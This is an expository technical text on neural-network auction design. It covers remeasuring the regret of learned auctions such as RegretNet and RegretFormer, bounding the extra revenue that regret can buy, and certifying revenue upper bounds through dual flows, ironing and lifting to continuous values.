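A thorough random search can take longer than training the auction. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, it took 217 hours. You and colleagues propose a faster method:

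1. For each item, try 1,000 different reports while keeping the reports for all other items honest, and record the best one.
2. Take the largest gain from any of these single-item lies. True regret is at least this high, because a bidder could tell that lie.
3. Start a gradient search from each single-item lie and from a report that combines them all. For networks with more complicated incentives, add random starting points and slightly altered versions of the combined lie and the honest report.

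The first step takes 10,000 trials per bidder for ten items, whereas trying every combination would take 1,000¹⁰. For ALGnet with five bidders, the whole method took 1.2 hours and found a regret of 0.00525, against 0.00524 from the 217-hour search. With two items, You et al. could try every combination, and their estimates were within about 0.00001 of the true maximum.

| Network | Bidders, items | Revenue | Regret, original search | Regret, new search |
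|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3, 10 | 5.54 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 3, 10 | 5.55 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 3, 10 | 6.18 | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |
| RegretFormer, looser regret limit | 2, 2 | 0.902 | 0.0006 | 0.0217 |
| RegretFormer, stricter regret limit | 2, 2 | 0.862 | 0.00004 | 0.0183 |

When remeasured, RegretNet's regret was about the same, ALGnet's tripled and RegretFormer's rose about 70-fold. With the stricter limit and two items, RegretFormer's true regret was more than 400 times the original measurement. The regret of a fourth network, CITransNet, was 6 to 20 times the reported figure.

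RegretFormer's revenue of 6.18 is 0.87, or 16 percent, higher than item-wise Myerson's, but each of the three bidders could gain 0.37 on average by lying. Their combined gain of 1.10 is larger than the revenue improvement.

The second step also provides a quick check on published regret figures. For ALGnet with three bidders, the best single-item lie gained 0.0022 on average, so the original regret figure of 0.0016 was too low. The new figures could also be too low, because the final step is also a search and may miss the best lie.

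### How much revenue a small regret can buy

The extra revenue can be many times the regret, as the earlier example of a blurred sale showed. For one buyer, Rahme and colleagues prove an upper bound on this extra revenue by turning an auction with some regret into a truthful one.

Let P be the auction's revenue and R its regret. The seller lists every outcome the auction can produce with its price, cuts all the prices by the same fraction ε, and lets the buyer choose. This is truthful because the menu is fixed. Some buyers may switch to cheaper outcomes, but the discount is worth more on expensive ones. A buyer therefore switches to an outcome that was cheaper by d only if the matching lie would have gained them at least εd in the original auction. Switching thus lowers the average price before the discount by at most R/ε, and the new auction earns at least

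(1 − ε)(P − R/ε).

The best discount is ε = √(R/P), which gives (√P − √R)². The optimum must be at least this high, so an auction with regret R can exceed an optimum of P* by at most

2√(R·P*) + R.

For one buyer and two uniform items, the optimal revenue is 0.549, and a regret of 0.001 could raise revenue above it by up to 0.048, or almost 9 percent. RegretNet exceeded the optimum by only about 0.004. The bound on the excess depends on the square root of the regret, so cutting regret by a factor of 100 lowers the bound only about tenfold. In the ten-item case, RegretNet's revenue of 3.461 and regret of up to 0.003 guarantee that some truthful auction earns at least 3.26, which is less than the revenue from selling the bundle.

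The proof doesn't extend directly to several bidders, since two of them might switch to outcomes that include the same item. Cai and colleagues use a related theorem for several bidders whose values all rise slightly, for instance because the seller rounds them up. Some BIC auction for the higher values then earns at least (√P − √V)², where P is the revenue of a BIC auction for the original values and V is the average total increase in value when the seller gives each item to the bidder whose value for it rises most. The new auction may not be DSIC.

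### Turning incentive constraints into an upper bound

An upper bound on revenue must hold for every truthful auction. The linear program that lists every type can provide one through its dual, a second optimization problem in which every feasible solution gives an upper bound on the first problem's optimal value.

For each type t and possible lie t′, the slack is the bidder's gain from honesty minus the gain from that lie. Each lie gets a multiplier λ(t, t′) of zero or more, and the slacks, each times its multiplier, are added to expected revenue. In a truthful auction no slack is negative, so this total is at least the auction's revenue. The highest total over all allocation and payment rules, truthful or not, is therefore an upper bound on the revenue of any truthful auction. The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that make this bound as low as possible.

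Most choices of multipliers give an infinite bound. The payment from type t enters the total through revenue, through the slack on t's own lies and through the slack on other types' lies to report t. If these effects don't cancel, a huge payment makes the total as large as one likes. They cancel exactly when

Σ λ(t, t′) = f(t) + Σ λ(t′, t).

This is a flow conservation condition. Each type starts with an amount equal to its probability f(t), receives more from the types that might imitate it, and passes the total on to the types it might imitate. Staying out of the auction counts as one of the possible misreports, and all the flow eventually ends there.

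Once the payments cancel, the total depends only on who gets the item, and each type's probability of winning has the weight f(t)·φ(t), where

φ(t) = t − (1/f(t)) Σ λ(t′, t)(t′ − t).

This φ(t) is a virtual value. The deduction is the cost of making t's outcome more attractive to the types that flow into t. For each combination of types, the highest total comes from giving the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or to nobody if all are negative. The average of these highest totals is the upper bound on revenue.

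### Ironing as a loop in the flow

With one item, Myerson's virtual values come from sending all the flow to the next lower value. In the example with values 3, 4 and 8, each with probability 1/3, the value 8 sends 1/3 to 4. The value 4 adds its own 1/3 and sends 2/3 to 3, which sends the whole 1 to the exit. The virtual values are

φ(8) = 8, φ(4) = 4 − 3 × 1/3 × 4 = 0, φ(3) = 3 − 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 1,

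the same as before. For two such bidders, this flow gives an upper bound of 43/9, which is valid but higher than the optimum of 42/9.

Adding a loop that sends an extra 1/6 from 4 to 3 and 1/6 back from 3 to 4 lowers the bound. Inflow and outflow rise equally at both values, so the flow is still valid. The extra flow into 3 lowers φ(3) by 3 × 1/6 × 1 = 0.5. The flow into 4 comes from a lower value, so it raises φ(4) by 0.5. Both virtual values are now 0.5, and the bound is 42/9. The ironed auction earns exactly that, which proves that it is optimal. A larger loop would raise the bound again. With 1/3 in each direction, φ(4) would be 1, φ(3) would be 0, and the bound would return to 43/9.

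The loop also explains why the optimal auction treats 3 and 4 alike. An auction can reach the bound only if every type is indifferent between reporting its true value and making any false report that carries flow. With the loop, bidders with values 3 and 4 must both be indifferent between reporting 3 and reporting 4. Since the bidder with the higher value gains more from any increase in the chance of winning, both can be indifferent only if the two reports win equally often. Cai and colleagues iron any finite list of values by adding loops of this kind.

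### Several items and many possible routes

Flows work in the same way with several items, except that each type has a virtual value for each item. The types no longer lie on a line, so the flow can take many routes, and each gives a different bound.

In the earlier example, one buyer values each of two items at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and selling both as a bundle for 3 earns the optimal 2.25. If the flow from every other type goes straight to (1, 1), the type that values both items at 1, the positive virtual values add up to 4 for type (2, 2), 3 for each mixed type and 0 for (1, 1). The bound is the average of these totals, 2.5. If the flow from (2, 2) is instead split equally between the two mixed types and passes through them to (1, 1), the totals become 4, 2.5, 2.5 and 0. The bound then falls to 2.25, which proves that no truthful auction can earn more than the bundle.

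For any finite list of types, the best flow gives a bound equal to the optimal revenue. Finding that flow is as hard as solving the original linear program, but any valid flow gives a valid bound, so an approximate solution is still useful. RegretNet lacks this advantage because its approximate solutions may not be truthful.

### A network that produces only valid flows

In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues used this property to find upper bounds with a neural network. They bounded DSIC revenue, which requires a separate flow for each combination of the rivals' values. If two bidders each have 50 possible values for each of two items, each bidder has 2,500 types and 2,500³ multipliers, or about 15.6 billion.

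The network calculates these multipliers as needed instead of storing them. It takes the rivals' values as input and outputs, for each of the bidder's types, the share of its flow that goes to each other type and the share that exits. The shares add up to 1, and at least a tiny share always exits, so the flow can't circulate forever and a system of linear equations has exactly one solution for the amounts. In the example with 3, 4 and 8, apart from the tiny required exits, all the ironed flow from 8 goes to 4 and all the flow from 4 goes to 3. A seventh of the flow from 3 goes back to 4, and the rest exits.

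The training procedure samples combinations of values, calculates the virtual values and adjusts the network's weights to lower the average of each item's highest positive virtual value. A badly trained network gives a bound that is too high but still valid. After training, Jiang and colleagues calculated the final bound over the whole grid, so it doesn't depend on a sample.

### From a grid to continuous values

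An upper bound on revenue for a grid of values doesn't automatically hold for continuous values. Jiang and colleagues round every value up to the next grid point, which cannot lower the optimal revenue when there is one item. With several items, however, Cai and colleagues point out that the optimal revenue can fall when a buyer's values rise, so the optimum for the rounded values might be too low to bound the optimum for the original ones.

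The lifting method of Jiang and colleagues solves this problem for uniform values. It copies the flow between two grid points to the continuous values around them, connecting points in the same position relative to their grid points. In the earlier example of one item, one uniform buyer and a grid of ten values from 0.1 to 1, the grid flow from 0.7 to 0.6 becomes a flow from 0.63 to 0.53, from 0.64 to 0.54 and so on. Each step still covers a distance of 0.1 and carries the same amount relative to the probability, so the deduction doesn't change. The virtual value therefore falls by exactly the amount of the rounding, from 0.2 at the grid point 0.6 to 0.2 − 0.07 = 0.13 at 0.53.

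Lifting gives a bound that is valid for continuous values and lower than the grid value. In this example, the grid gives 0.30, the lifted bound is 0.275 and the true optimum is 0.25. The table shows the results for two bidders and two items with values uniform on [0,1].

| Values per item | Exact optimum on the grid | Learned bound on the grid | Lifted bound for continuous values |
|---|---|---|---|
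| 2 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | 1.1861 |
| 4 | 1.2275 | 1.2276 | 1.0422 |
| 8 | 1.0574 | 1.0582 | 0.9597 |
| 10 | 1.0212 | 1.0234 | 0.9437 |
| 12 | too large to solve | 1.0000 | 0.9342 |
| 25 | too large to solve | 0.9433 | 0.9117 |
| 50 | too large to solve | 0.9082 | 0.8919 |

The linear program's result falls from 1.5625 to 1.0212 as the grid gets finer, so most of the excess in the first figure came from rounding. The 1.5625 agrees with Yao's formula, by which the best DSIC auction earns 3.125 when the values are 1 and 2, and so half that when they are 0.5 and 1. At ten values per item, the learned bound is 0.2 percent above the exact answer, and the network still works on grids too large for the linear program.

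The theorem about slightly higher values would also connect the 50-value grid to continuous values, but it would give a bound of about 1.25, only slightly below 1.33, the average total value when each item goes to the bidder who values it most.

### The certified bounds

An upper bound is certified if a valid flow proves it. The next table compares the bounds for two items with uniformly distributed values with the revenue from learned auctions and from running Myerson's auction separately for each item.

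| Bidders | Item-wise Myerson | GemNet | Certified upper bound | RegretNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.876 | 0.892 | 0.908 |
| 3 | 1.063 | 1.079 | 1.120 | 1.111 |

GemNet is exactly truthful, so its two-bidder revenue of 0.876 is a lower bound on the best DSIC revenue, for which the upper bound is 0.892. GemNet's revenue is within 1.8 percent of the upper bound with two bidders and 3.7 percent with three. Item-wise Myerson, which needs no training, earns at least 93 percent of the optimum with two bidders and 95 percent with three.

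GemNet may be closer to the optimum than these gaps suggest. For one buyer and two items, where the optimum is known, a lifted bound from a 50-value grid was 0.558, which is 1.6 percent too high. If the bound is about as loose with two bidders, that looseness accounts for most of the 1.8 percent gap. The earlier one-buyer bound of 0.552 came from a 200-value grid.

RegretNet's 0.908 is above the certified bound, so no DSIC auction can earn that much, although its measured regret was only 0.001. The grid's own bound was also 0.908, so it wouldn't have revealed the problem without lifting. The result applies only to that training run, since Dütting and colleagues originally reported 0.878 for the same problem, which is below the bound. With three bidders, RegretNet's 1.111 is also below the bound, so the bound can't be used to determine whether that revenue is achievable.

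RegretFormer also exceeded the bound in the tests by You and colleagues, which averaged revenue over 10,000 samples. With two bidders, two items and the looser regret limit, it earned 0.902, which is 0.010 above the bound. The standard error is roughly 0.004, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. The original search for lies had found a regret of only 0.0006. Comparing revenue with the bound can reveal a violation without such a search, but only if the violation pushes revenue above the bound. With the stricter limit, RegretFormer earned 0.862, so the comparison would have missed its regret of 0.018.

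### Distributions that are not uniform

Lifting works well for uniform values because every grid cell has the same probability and spread of values. Jiang and colleagues also tested the density 2(1 − v), which makes high values rare. With two items, the grid bound was 0.588 for two bidders and 0.760 for three, compared with GemNet's revenue of 0.558 and 0.733. These bounds hold for the rounded values but not necessarily for the continuous ones. The calculation also stops at a value of 0.99 because the virtual value formula divides by the density, which is zero at 1.

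For other distributions, Jiang and colleagues prove that the grid bound is valid after adding a correction equal to the number of items, times the grid spacing, times the average inflow relative to each type's probability (using the bidder with the largest inflow). They describe the corrected bound as loose on coarse grids, but a finer grid alone may not tighten it. In the example with one uniform buyer and ten values, the flow that moves one grid point at a time has a correction of 0.45, which raises the bound from 0.30 to 0.75. With 100 values, the grid bound is 0.255 and the correction is 0.495, so the total is still 0.75, three times the optimum. The correction does not shrink because the flow takes ten times as many steps, each a tenth as long. It can vanish on finer grids only if the flow takes steps that are long compared with the grid spacing.

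The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of items, and the largest case with continuous values has three bidders and two items. The certificates also apply only to DSIC auctions. A BIC auction might earn more than 0.892 from two bidders, since the BIC auction earned 2 percent more than the DSIC auction in the two-value example based on Yao's formulas.
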